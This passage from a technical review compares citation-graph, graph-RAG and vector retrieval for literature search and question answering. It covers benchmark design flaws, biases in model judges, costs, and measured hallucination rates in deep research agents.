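$$\Delta(u,v) = \frac{\text{claims in } u \text{ that some claim in } v \text{ supports}}{\text{all claims in } u}, \qquad w(u \to v) = \frac{\Delta(u,v)}{\sqrt{\text{age of } v}}$$

The walker is more likely to follow links with a higher weight $w$. A link to a four-year-old paper that supports four of the five claims has a $\Delta$ of 0.8 and a weight of 0.4. A link to a one-year-old paper with the same support has a weight of 0.8. In the experiments, CRASE removed every link with a $\Delta$ of 0.75 or less, so a cited paper had to support at least four claims. This should stop a famous paper from rising in the ranking just because many papers cite it in passing. Three experts judged 50 links without knowing CRASE's decisions, and the majority agreed with CRASE on whether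 to keep or remove the link in 84% of cases.

Hazra and colleagues tested CRASE on a collection of about 500,000 papers on AI and related fields. Two of their three test sets come from LitSearch, a 2024 benchmark that pairs literature-search questions with the papers that answer them. They used its manually written questions from two conferences, and the collection had answers to 114 questions from ACL and 60 from ICLR. For the third set, they turned 98 recent papers into questions and used each paper's reference list as the answer. The table gives recall@50.

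| Method | ACL | ICLR | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using o4-mini | 22.94% | 12.20% | 31.65% |
| Agent using Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.94% | 12.20% | 31.65% |
| SPECTER2 with embeddings of the links | 26.29% | 20.12% | 34.46% |
| CRASE | 38.48% | 37.20% | 35.72% |

On the ICLR questions, CRASE found three times as many of the correct papers as either agent, and it cost $0.37 per question compared with about $2. Hazra and colleagues describe the agents as deep research agents built on proprietary models. However, the design of the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that citation links work better than agentic search.

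Both agents could search only the papers that CRASE's own citation expansion had collected, through a single tool based on a small embedding model called bge-base. The agents ordered their results differently, and their recall differed slightly at most shorter list lengths, but at 50 results it was identical to two decimal places on all three test sets. Two different language models are unlikely to tie three times by chance, so the search tool probably limited which papers could reach the top 50. Commercial products such as OpenAI Deep Research are not confined to a fixed pool of papers.

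The experiment therefore compares ways of ranking papers that citations had already supplied. On the LitSearch questions, CRASE's walk ranked them much better than the agents using one small embedding model did. The result doesn't show how CRASE would compare with a stronger embedding model, or with an agent that can run new searches on the whole collection. It also doesn't show whether checking the claims helped, because Hazra and colleagues report no run with plain citation links.

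The choice of seeds may also inflate CRASE's results. The main results use seeds chosen because they are recent today, even when the question is older. In a version of CRASE with a different model for extracting claims, ICLR recall@50 fell from 36.6% to 29.9% when the seeds were instead recent relative to the question's year. Later papers have had time to cite the correct answers, which probably gives the walk more routes to them, but someone asking about this year's research has no later papers to start from.

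### What expansion costs in a short list

Because a list of results has a fixed length, each paper that expansion adds displaces one that text search would have returned. Titiya, Khoja and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *SAGE*. Their program retrieves a few seeds, collects their direct neighbours in a graph, ranks them by similarity to the question and adds the top ones to the results.

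Titiya and colleagues used the scholarly graph from STaRK, the benchmark on which Polonuer and colleagues had tested their agent. When the seeds came from combined vector and keyword search, adding their neighbours in the graph raised recall in lists of about ten results or more, but could lower it in shorter lists. They attribute the losses to the graph's short titles and abstracts, which make it hard to tell a relevant neighbour from a loosely related one. A researcher who wants one key paper may therefore be better off with plain search, while someone preparing a systematic review can accept a few irrelevant neighbours for better coverage.

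Seed quality made a bigger difference. The table shows recall@20 on the scholarly graph before and after expansion, for 84 questions written by people and 2,664 generated ones.

| Source of the seeds | Human questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector and keyword search | 46.6% → 46.4% | 51.5% → 52.9% |
| Agent that queries the graph database | 53.5% → 56.4% | 66.4% → 70.1% |

With good seeds, the neighbours are more likely to be useful. With poor ones, expansion collects papers related to the wrong thing.

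The threshold of ten results is specific to this graph. On a collection of Wikipedia passages and tables, the same method helped more in shorter lists, adding 5.7 points of recall at 20 results and 2.8 at 100. About 9.7 million of the scholarly graph's 36.9 million links are citations, and 13 million are similarity links that Titiya and colleagues added, so the results are better evidence about expansion in general than about citations.

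*Microsoft Academic Graph Information Retrieval for Research Recommendation and Assistance* (2025) tested a system that finds starting papers by semantic similarity, then uses a small neural network to decide which citations to follow from them. On a test set of 1,000 papers, the system scored below keyword search, vector search and a combination of the two. It was an early version that its developers thought needed more tuning, so the result shows only that adding citations does not guarantee better results.

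### Targets taken from the graph itself

A graph method can also score well because the same graph helped to choose the answers counted as correct. Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clear case in *SurveyGraph* because they tested their system with and without this advantage. SurveyGraph writes literature surveys from a graph whose links record, for example, that one method extends or improves another.

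The first test measured how many of each topic's "core papers" each method found. SurveyGraph had selected these papers with a score based partly on how well connected each one was in its graph. Graph-aware retrieval found 37.3% of them and keyword search found 21.6%. Without the step that follows links to neighbouring papers, graph-aware retrieval found 21.9%, so nearly all of its advantage came from the links.

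In Yuan and colleagues' second test, the targets were papers that existing surveys had cited but SurveyGraph had not picked as core papers. This time, following the typed links found only 15.3% of the targets in the first five results, compared with 25.2% for keyword search. The best of the seven methods found 35.7%. It combined bibliographic information with another form of keyword matching and did not use the typed links.

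Some of the drop could come from a difference in method between the two tests. The first used the full graph method, which also scores papers by topic and by their importance in the graph, while the second used only the typed links. But the choice of targets probably helped the graph method in the first test, since graph retrieval beat keyword search on targets from its own graph and lost on outside ones. Adding the typed links to keyword search raised recall slightly, from 25.2% to 26.1%, so they may still be useful as a supplement. Errors in the links could be part of the problem, since human annotators found no support for 31.5% of 108 sampled links.

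### Reference lists as the answer key

Many tests of literature search have a milder form of the same problem. Asking experts to list every relevant paper is expensive, so researchers take a published paper, turn its topic into a question, and count the works in its reference list as the correct answers.

Suppose a review cites 40 papers, and its authors found 15 of them in the bibliographies of the other 25. A citation method that starts from one of the 25 can retrace the authors' steps and will score well. A vector search might find another paper that is just as relevant but that the authors never came across, and the test would count it as a mistake. The score therefore partly measures how closely a system imitates the authors' search, which favors methods that search the same way.

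An agent may also find the answers directly. If it lists the papers that cite one of the 40, it may reach the review itself, which contains the whole answer key. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026), which uses citations to test searches for datasets, warns that an agent with web access could do this. It also notes that scientists cite the datasets they used but rarely the alternatives that would have worked as well. For example, a study that used one satellite record of rainfall typically doesn't cite the others, so a search that returns them scores lower. The measure also favours datasets that are already well known.

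In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) found a large apparent benefit from following citations when they tried to recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers. Keyword searches of scholarly databases found at most about 15% of the references, however many results they returned. Following the bibliographies of the papers already found raised that share above 80%.

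That increase shows that bibliographies lead to thousands of papers that the keyword searches had missed. But reaching 80% took a list of 10,000 papers for each query paper. In the first 100 results, the best version found 22%. That version used an embedding model to rank the papers found through citations, and it beat a version in which language models argued for and against each paper. Treating citations and embeddings only as competing methods would miss how they worked together here.

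Sahu and colleagues then asked whether the reference lists should be the standard. A language model rated how relevant each reference was to the citing paper, and did the same for equally long lists from the automatic rankers. It judged only 51% of the papers' own references at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the two best rankers. Authors were also about two and a half times as likely as those rankers to choose work by the authors themselves or a direct collaborator.

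The model saw only the title and abstract of each reference, so a reference for a standard tool that many machine learning papers use, such as the Adam optimiser, could look irrelevant. The 51% therefore doesn't mean that half of all citations are bad. The rankers also selected papers by similarity of topic, which is close to what the model was scoring. Still, if many references in an answer key were cited for reasons other than topic, recall against that key is a poor measure of how well a system finds relevant papers.

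A citation method's advantage at predicting a review paper's references seems to come more from following the particular links the review's authors followed than from a preference for famous papers. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tried to predict these references by similarity of meaning, then gave extra weight to more cited or more recent papers. Either change generally lowered recall. Among papers on the same subject, the review authors had no strong preference for the most cited or the newest.

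CRASE's results are a partial exception. Its lead over the agents was smallest on the one set that used reference lists as answers, where this bias should have helped it most. But the agents there ranked papers from the same citation neighbourhood, so any advantage it gave would have helped them too.

### New papers and separate fields

An agent that only works backwards through bibliographies will never reach a new paper, because nobody has cited it yet. To find it, the agent has to list the papers that cite an older work, and it may see only a fraction of them. For example, when Pan and colleagues built their answer lists, they collected all the references of each seed paper but at most 30 of the papers citing it. If the seed has thousands of citations, a paper from last month can easily be left out.

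CRASE collects citing papers too, but its walk moves only from a paper to the works it cites, and its jumps lead back to the seeds. Under its formula, an uncited paper scores zero unless it is a seed, whereas a vector index can still find it. CRASE therefore has to get new papers from its opening text search, which may be why it favours recent seeds.

Papers in separate fields are harder to connect through citations. *Video Storytelling* shows that a citation can connect papers that use different words for similar work, but it was cited by researchers in its own community. Swanson's two literatures, on Raynaud's and fish oil, barely cited each other. An agent following citations from a Raynaud's paper in 1985 would mostly have found more papers on Raynaud's, however thoroughly it searched. It would have needed a new text search to reach the fish oil literature, after which citations could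 have helped it collect the rest of those papers.

None of these benchmarks tests that kind of search. ScholarQuest and the LitSearch questions used here cover only computer science. PaSaMaster's requests cover 38 disciplines, but each describes one set of papers that meet the same conditions. A test of discovery would need questions whose answers lie in two literatures that don't cite each other. Its answer key could not be built from reference lists, because a paper that cited both literatures would already have made the connection.

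## Graph and vector retrieval compared on multi-step questions

Finding more of the right papers helps only if the model then answers correctly, so in the tests below a program or a second model scores the answers that a language model writes from the retrieved text. A graph system can do better on such a test because its links lead to evidence that a similarity search misses, but also because it searched a smaller collection, gave the model more text, or produced longer answers that the judge preferred. The last three advantages all appear in the best-known comparisons and account for much of the reported benefit.

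### Single facts and multi-step questions

In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) gave every method the same documents, the same embedding model (OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002) and chunks of about 256 tokens. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers in the main tests. Natural Questions contains real Google searches that one passage can usually answer. HotpotQA questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages, and MultiHop-RAG questions draw on several news articles. The scores for Natural Questions and HotpotQA are F1, which here measures an answer's word overlap with the reference answer.

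| Method | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% |
| GraphRAG, local mode | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% |
| GraphRAG, community summaries | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% |
| Triples alone | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% |

Vector retrieval did best on single facts, and the two better graph methods did best on multi-step questions, but by only two to four points. Triples without their source text did badly everywhere. The extracted graphs contained only about 66% of the entities that were correct answers, so they lacked the answer to about a third of the questions.

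MultiHop-RAG also sorts its questions by type. In the table, "inference" questions require deducing the answer from several articles, and "temporal" questions depend on the order of events. The correct response to the unanswerable questions is that the articles don't contain enough information.

| Type of question | Vector retrieval | GraphRAG, local mode | HippoRAG 2 | Triples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
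| Inference | 92.2% | 86.9% | 91.5% | 55.8% |
| Comparison | 57.6% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 22.6% |
| Temporal | 30.7% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 18.7% |
| Unanswerable | 96.0% | 80.1% | 85.7% | 98.7% |

Nearly all the graph methods' advantage came from the temporal questions. Vector retrieval was slightly ahead on inference questions, which seem most similar to Swanson's problem.

The last row is the experiment's closest measure of hallucination, and graph retrieval generally did worse on it than vector retrieval. The model wrongly answered 4% of the unanswerable questions with vector retrieval, 14% with HippoRAG 2, 20% with GraphRAG's local mode and 81% with community summaries. This is probably because a graph returns a lot of material connected to the subject of a question, which the model wrongly uses as evidence. Triples alone produced the fewest false answers, but only because the model so often had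 no information to answer from. This is the abstention problem again, since the system answered only 41% of all questions correctly, and declining the rest doesn't make it trustworthy.

When the larger Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, building a better graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini raised GraphRAG's overall accuracy from 71.2% to 75.1%. But Llama also invented answers more often, as the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined fell from 88.7% to 81.1%.

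### Giving both methods the same amount of text

In the MultiHop-RAG test, GraphRAG's local mode passed the model 9,770 tokens per question, while vector retrieval passed it 3,631. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B and let vector retrieval return enough extra chunks to match GraphRAG's token count. Vector retrieval's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 71.0%, nearly matching GraphRAG's 71.2%.

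Han and colleagues conclude that length can't explain all the differences. This is right for temporal questions, where GraphRAG still led by 49.1% to 43.7%, but length explains almost all of the difference in overall accuracy. Length may also explain their finding that the two methods work well together. Giving the model the results of both raised accuracy on MultiHop-RAG by 6.4% over the best single method, but it also gave the model more to read.

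HippoRAG 2 is less open to this objection because it returns ordinary passages. In a further test on long documents, it used almost the same number of tokens to generate answers as vector retrieval did (624,000 and 622,000). On questions that spanned several documents, HippoRAG 2 scored 40.3% and vector retrieval 35.1%, but on questions about a single document, HippoRAG 2 scored 33.8% and vector retrieval 37.5%. HippoRAG 2's lead of about three points on HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG is therefore the better estimate of what links contribute in this study.

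Han and colleagues also tested the methods with repeated search, using IRCoT, a procedure that alternates between retrieving text and reasoning about it. Repeated search improved both graph and vector retrieval, and the graph methods typically stayed ahead on MultiHop-RAG. However, GraphRAG's local mode did very badly on the unanswerable questions when it searched repeatedly. These results are modest evidence that a graph still helps an agent that can search repeatedly, though the model tested had only eight billion parameters and is a weak agent by current standards.

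### Questions graded by difficulty

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, argue that standard benchmarks are too easy to show what graphs can do. The four levels of their benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, are retrieving a fact, reasoning across several facts, summarising, and creative writing based on the source. Its sources are little-known novels from before the twentieth century and clinical guidelines on cancer. Of all the texts used in these comparisons, the guidelines are the closest to research literature. The other comparisons use Wikipedia, news, textbooks or, in Kore and Krishnan's *Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), companies' quarterly filings.

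The table compares HippoRAG 2, the strongest graph method overall, with vector retrieval followed by reranking. GPT-4o-mini generated the answers. Three quarters of the score is factual agreement with a reference answer, and the rest is embedding similarity.

| Task | Novels, vector | Novels, HippoRAG 2 | Guidelines, vector | Guidelines, HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.3 |
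| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Summary | 51.3 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 68.1 |

On the novels, the results follow the pattern Xiang and colleagues expected. The two methods tie on facts, and the graph leads by 10 to 13 points on all the harder tasks. On the guidelines, the graph leads by only about three points in complex reasoning, and vector retrieval produces better summaries. The choice of graph method matters more than the choice between graphs and vectors. GraphRAG's local mode scored 47.0 on complex reasoning about the guidelines, well below plain vector retrieval.

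The way the questions were written probably favors the graphs. GPT-4.1 first converted the texts into a graph, and a model then wrote questions about chains of triples taken from it. For complex reasoning, the model was instructed to write questions that span at least three triples, preferably ones that aren't next to each other in the chain. One result is "How did Hinze's agreement with Felicia relate to the perception of England's rulers?", which a reader of the novel seems unlikely to ask. Xiang and colleagues define difficulty by the number of triples a question needs and the number of hops between them. Harder questions therefore require following more links, so a system that follows links is likely to do well. In the first SurveyGraph test, the graph also helped to choose the correct answers, although in this benchmark each system built its own graph.

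GraphRAG-Bench also reports faithfulness for the creative tasks, which is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. Vector retrieval scored 49% on the novels and 37% on the guidelines, while HippoRAG 2 scored 50% and 59%. Links were therefore associated with fewer unsupported claims on the guidelines and almost no difference on the novels. HippoRAG 2's predecessor reached 72% and 69%, but it gave the model about seven times as much text, and more text supports more claims. RAPTOR, which arranges passages under a tree of summaries and has no links between entities, reached 71% and 60%. Retelling a scene as a newspaper article also encourages some invention, so these figures are hard to apply to a literature review.

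### Three biases in model judges

Long-answer questions rarely have a single correct answer, so researchers often show two systems' answers to a language model and ask which is better. Some of the strongest results for graphs come from this method. LightRAG retrieves entities and relations that match a question's keywords, along with their immediate neighbours. It reportedly beat vector retrieval on 66.7% of questions about a collection of agricultural textbooks.

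Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested this kind of judge by having it compare LightRAG with itself. They ran the system twice on the same questions, so neither set of answers should have won. Under the usual procedure, GPT-4o-mini preferred one set 90% of the time. Four other models made the same kind of error. Zeng and colleagues trace it to three biases:

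- **Position.** The judge tends to prefer whichever answer it reads first. Swapping the order of two answers could change the win rate by more than 30 points, and earlier evaluations had kept the order fixed.
- **Length.** The judge prefers longer answers. Among answers averaging about 200 tokens, a difference of only 25 tokens could open a gap of over 50 points in win rate. Even adding meaningless words could help.
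- **Trial.** The judge's verdicts vary from run to run. In five repetitions of one comparison, a graph method won twice, vector retrieval won twice and one was a tie, so a researcher who ran the test once could have reported any result.

To correct for position, the researchers had the judge score each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the scores. To correct for length, they had the system with the shorter answer rewrite it to match the longer one, and discarded the 15% of pairs whose lengths still differed too much. They repeated the whole evaluation 25 times and allowed ties.

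They also replaced the questions. Earlier studies had used the opening and closing passages of each document to generate questions, some of which no retrieval system could answer from the text. One such question for a Harry Potter novel was what quantitative methods could predict box office success. They generated the new questions from a knowledge graph and the source passages, which if anything should favour graph retrieval.

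LightRAG's win rate against vector retrieval on the agricultural textbooks fell from 66.7% to 39.1%, but the new figure allows for ties. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, two equal systems would each win 40%. Zeng and colleagues found vector retrieval slightly ahead of LightRAG overall. The other two graph methods they tested, Microsoft's GraphRAG and FastGraphRAG, beat vector retrieval, but on average their win rates were less than eight percentage points above their loss rates. FastGraphRAG, which performed best, ranks its results with personalised PageRank, much as HippoRAG 2 does. The graph methods did relatively better on the larger collections and on questions about many connected entities.

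Han and colleagues found the same position bias when they compared summaries of meetings. GPT-4o chose the summary from GraphRAG's local mode as more comprehensive 97% of the time when it came first and 12% when it came second. The newer GPT-5.4 showed a smaller bias. When the results were averaged over both orders, GPT-5.4 judged GraphRAG's community summaries more comprehensive than vector retrieval only 3% of the time, though it judged them slightly more varied. Edge and colleagues had reported that GraphRAG won on both counts, but they asked about whole collections, while Han and colleagues asked mostly about particular people or events. The two results therefore don't strictly conflict, but GraphRAG's advantage in comprehensiveness doesn't seem to extend to specific questions.

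### RAGSearch and its two collections

These studies mostly compare systems that retrieve once. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent that searches repeatedly still needs a graph. Its benchmark, RAGSearch, connects the same kinds of agent to either a vector index or one of five graph methods.

The agent Search-o1 searches whenever its reasoning reaches a gap and condenses what it finds. GraphSearch splits the question into smaller ones and checks whether it has enough evidence. Neither needs special training. The other two agents, Search-R1 for vectors and Graph-R1 for graphs, learned to search through reinforcement learning. All of them used Qwen2.5 7B as the language model, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right words anywhere. The table averages the results for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

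| Search method | Vector retrieval | Best graph method | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 |
| Trained agents | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues report that, averaged across the two untrained agents, the gap between graph and vector retrieval narrowed only from 27.2 to 26.6 points. The average hides opposite results. The gap grew with GraphSearch and shrank with Search-o1, where the graph methods got worse while vector retrieval stayed the same. Taken at face value, this is a serious problem for the view that repeated searching can make up for a missing graph.

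However, the vector index and the graphs did not cover the same text. Vector retrieval searched a 2018 copy of the whole of Wikipedia, which is usually divided into about 21 million passages. Fan and colleagues built the graphs from the passages that come with each benchmark question. HotpotQA supplies ten passages per question, two containing the evidence and eight distractors. Even if the HotpotQA graph pooled the passages for all 7,405 test questions, it would cover at most about 74,000 passages, and the vector index would have nearly 300 times as many. The graph would also be certain to contain the evidence. The difference in size alone makes vector retrieval worse, as the "drowning in documents" effect shows.

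A second, smaller bias is that the graph column shows the best of five methods for each benchmark, while only one vector retrieval method was tested. With Search-o1 on HotpotQA, two of the five graph methods (GraphRAG and RAPTOR) scored below vector retrieval even though their search was easier.

RAGSearch can't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the smaller collection. On three sets of mostly one-step questions, the gap with one retrieval was only 0.5 points, although the benchmark paper describes the graphs for those sets as built in the same way. This suggests that the mismatch isn't the whole explanation, but a large collection may also matter less for one-step questions. They usually name the thing they ask about, which makes the right passage easy to find even among millions. Multi-step questions, like the earlier one about film directors, often don't.

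Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues ran a cleaner test of HippoRAG 2, which they developed. They compared it with NV-Embed-v2, a much stronger embedding model than the one in Han and colleagues' study. Both systems searched the same passages, roughly 6,000 to 12,000 for each benchmark. The researchers asked 1,000 questions from each benchmark, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. The scores are F1.

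| Benchmark | NV-Embed-v2 | HippoRAG 2 | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75.3 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| MuSiQue | 45.7 | 48.6 | 38.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 58.6 |

HippoRAG 2's average lead is 4.2 points, less than a sixth of the gap in RAGSearch. Most of that lead comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose creators used links in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, to generate questions. HippoRAG 2's developers were testing their own system, so even 4.2 points may be a slight overestimate. GraphRAG scored lower than the embedding model on all three question sets.

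Results on HotpotQA depend heavily on the design of the test. The best graph method led vector retrieval by 27.7 points in RAGSearch, by 3.0 in Han and colleagues' study, and by 0.2 here. The studies also used different models and scoring rules, which affect the gap. When Fan and colleagues scored their own HotpotQA results by F1, the gap fell to 13.6 points with a single retrieval and to 2.5 with Search-o1. On MuSiQue, however, the F1 gap was larger with Search-o1 (19.6 points) than with a single retrieval (12.1).

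### Larger models

Fan and colleagues report that the advantage of graphs shrinks as models improve, as expected if graphs mainly help weak models. For their trained agents, the average gap across four benchmarks fell from 14.7 points with a model of three billion parameters to 9.8 with seven billion. But more than half of the narrowing comes from Natural Questions, where most questions need one step and the larger vector agent overtook the graph agent. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue alone, the average gap fell from 22.9 to 20.1. For the untrained Search-o1, moving from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the four-benchmark average gap from 7.8 to 7.2, but the gap on MuSiQue widened from 19.8 to 23.4.

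In two other studies, by contrast, the graph's lead grew with model size, and each study used the same collection for graph and vector retrieval. On the clinical guidelines, Xiang and colleagues found that HippoRAG 2's lead grew from 1.0 point with a 3-billion-parameter model to 4.8 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. Surprisingly, its lead with the larger model was greatest on simple facts (8.4 points) and smallest on creative writing (1.2). In Han and colleagues' tests on MultiHop-RAG, before they equalised the amount of text, GraphRAG's lead grew from 2.0 points with the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 5.4 with the 70-billion-parameter one. A larger model may be better at using what a graph retrieves. It may also be better at deciding what to search for next, which would help vector retrieval more, but only in tests that allow repeated searches.

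All of these models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the trend between them is a poor guide to current agents. Li and colleagues ran more relevant tests with GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in which the graph-guided agent scored only one or two points higher than agents that could also search repeatedly. The agents may have differed in more than the graph, but such a small lead is much closer to the results of the cleaner experiments with smaller models than to those of RAGSearch.

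### What a graph costs and when it repays

A small gain in accuracy can be worthwhile if it is cheap. Fan and colleagues measured the price of building each kind of graph with GPT-4o-mini. The last two columns apply those prices to a collection of 1,000 papers, assuming 10,000 tokens per paper. HyperGraphRAG is a method whose links can join more than two entities.

| Method | Price per million tokens | Tokens retrieved per question | Price for 1,000 papers | Questions needed to repay |
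|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearRAG | $0 | 4,600 | $0 | 0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | $2.85 | 3,229 | $28.50 | 950 |
| HyperGraphRAG | $3.93 | 1,680 | $39.30 | 1,310 |
| RAPTOR | $6.38 | 814 | $63.80 | 2,127 |
| GraphRAG | $13.19 | 22,160 | $131.90 | 4,397 |

LinearRAG costs nothing in model fees because it doesn't use a language model to extract relations, though it still needs about 40 minutes of computing per million tokens. The number of questions needed to repay the others is

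$$N = \frac{\text{price per million tokens} \times \text{millions of tokens}}{\text{net benefit per question}}$$

The table assumes a net benefit of three cents per question, as would result if a graph raised accuracy by three percentage points and each additional correct answer were worth a dollar. HippoRAG 2 achieved a gain of that size on HotpotQA in Han and colleagues' study. The number of questions needed to recover the cost falls in proportion as the value of a correct answer rises, so at ten dollars per additional correct answer, HippoRAG 2 recovers its cost after 95 questions.

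The assumption favors GraphRAG. With equal amounts of text, its lead on MultiHop-RAG was only 0.16 points before rounding. That lead is worth 0.16 cents per question, so GraphRAG would need more than 80,000 questions to recover its cost. It would never do so on single-fact questions, where vector retrieval scored higher.

Graphs can also cost more per question. At a dollar per million tokens, GraphRAG's 22,160 tokens would cost 2.2 cents per question, most of a three-cent benefit. If this cost has to be subtracted from the benefit, the break-even point rises from about 4,400 questions to about 17,000. Zeng and colleagues measured far more tokens per question for GraphRAG, 326,200 compared with 4,213 for vector retrieval, because it calls the model repeatedly to sort community summaries. HippoRAG 2 retrieves little text, but it calls a language model to filter triples. In Han and colleagues'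 test on long conversations, this filtering used 11.3 million tokens, more than twice as many as writing the answers. Overall accuracy rose from 51.1% to 52.5%, and total token use rose from 4.9 million to 17.4 million.

A graph can save money when it shortens an agent's search. Using a graph saved Li and colleagues' agent 21 tool calls per question with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If each call cost a tenth of a cent, that would save 2.1 cents per question, and a graph of 1,000 papers built at HippoRAG 2's price would pay for itself after about 1,400 questions, even if it didn't improve any answers.

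The cost of building a graph grows with the size of the collection, while the benefit grows with the number of questions. A graph of 2.46 million papers, the size of the Agents-K1 collection, would cost about $70,000 at HippoRAG 2's price and about $324,000 at GraphRAG's. At a benefit of three cents per question, it would take 2.3 million and 10.8 million questions, respectively, to recover these costs. A public search service could conceivably receive that many, but a single research group could not. A group could instead use vector retrieval to find the 300 papers most relevant to a review and build a graph of only those, which would cost $8.55 at HippoRAG 2's price and pay for itself after 285 questions.

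## How errors arise and spread in long research runs

An agent has many more chances to go wrong when it takes fifty steps, keeps notes and writes a report than when it runs a single search about Raynaud's and diet. A mistake in its notes can also misdirect everything after it. If recorded links keep an agent from inventing steps, they should help most in long runs, but that depends on which errors these runs contain, and scores for final answers don't show that.

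### The arithmetic of length

The formula for a path of extracted links also applies to the steps of a run, as long as errors are independent and the agent corrects nothing. With accuracy $p$ per step, a run of $n$ steps is free of errors with probability $p^n$. At 98% accuracy, that is only about 0.36 for 50 steps, so nearly two thirds of such runs contain an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a clean run falls to $s$:

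$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A run has an even chance ($s = 0.5$) of avoiding errors for about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. This is a good argument for graphs even if they improve accuracy only slightly. A graph that raised accuracy per step from 98% to 99% would increase the share of 50-step runs with no errors from 36% to 61%.

Real runs don't follow the formula closely, partly because errors come in clusters. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words paired with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error by the end of turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, so the model's accuracy must have fallen after the first turn.

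To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained wrong totals than when every total was right. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering mostly did not. Current research agents reason first, so the effect is probably weaker in them, although the models in this experiment were adding numbers, which is very different from reading papers.

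When errors cluster, more runs can be clean than the formula suggests. Suppose half of all runs have no errors and the other half have errors at 4% of their steps. The average accuracy per step is still 98%, but 56% of 50-step runs are clean, while the error-prone runs average two errors each. *LEAD* (2026) also describes clustering within runs, with most errors falling on a few hard steps. A check at those steps would help far more than the same check elsewhere.

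The formula is also too pessimistic because agents catch some of their mistakes, and because many steps, such as a search that finds nothing, don't affect the answer. If an agent fixes half its errors before using them, 61% of the 50-step runs end with no uncorrected errors. If only ten of the fifty steps affect the answer, the chance that all ten are right is 82%.

### Hallucinations in six research agents

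Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for hallucinations in whole runs, not just final reports. They tested research agents from Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source agent from Salesforce. For the commercial agents, they reconstructed each run from the plans, searches and interim summaries shown on the agent's web page. They then used a language model to split the plans, summaries and question into individual actions, claims and conditions, respectively.

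Their taxonomy has four categories, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | No retrieved document supports a claim (fabrication), or the cited document doesn't support it (misattribution) | The agent writes that fish oil cures Raynaud's, which none of its sources report |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves important evidence but doesn't use it | The Albany trial is among 200 results, and the agent passes over it |
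| Intent | The agent ignores a condition in the question or pursues something else | The question is about diet, and the agent looks for drugs |
| Propagation | The agent plans a step on the basis of an earlier hallucination | Having invented the cure, the agent searches for the dose that achieved it |

A program checks a cited claim in a report against the documents cited for it. If they don't support the claim, the program searches everything else the agent retrieved. It classifies the claim as misattributed if it finds support there and as fabricated if it doesn't. On existing test sets, the program was right for 95.2% of general claims and 87.3% of scientific ones.

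Zhan and colleagues deliberately used hard questions. They chose 75 of the 100 because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and created each of the other 25 by changing a condition in an answerable question so that it could no longer be answered.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Unused evidence (score) | Off-target actions | Ignored conditions | Actions built on earlier hallucinations |
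|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The score for unused evidence runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent skipped the most relevant material and used the least relevant. Grok's page doesn't show its plans, so three of its cells are empty. The checker's error rate on scientific claims is about as high as the fabrication rates, so differences of a few points between agents mean little.

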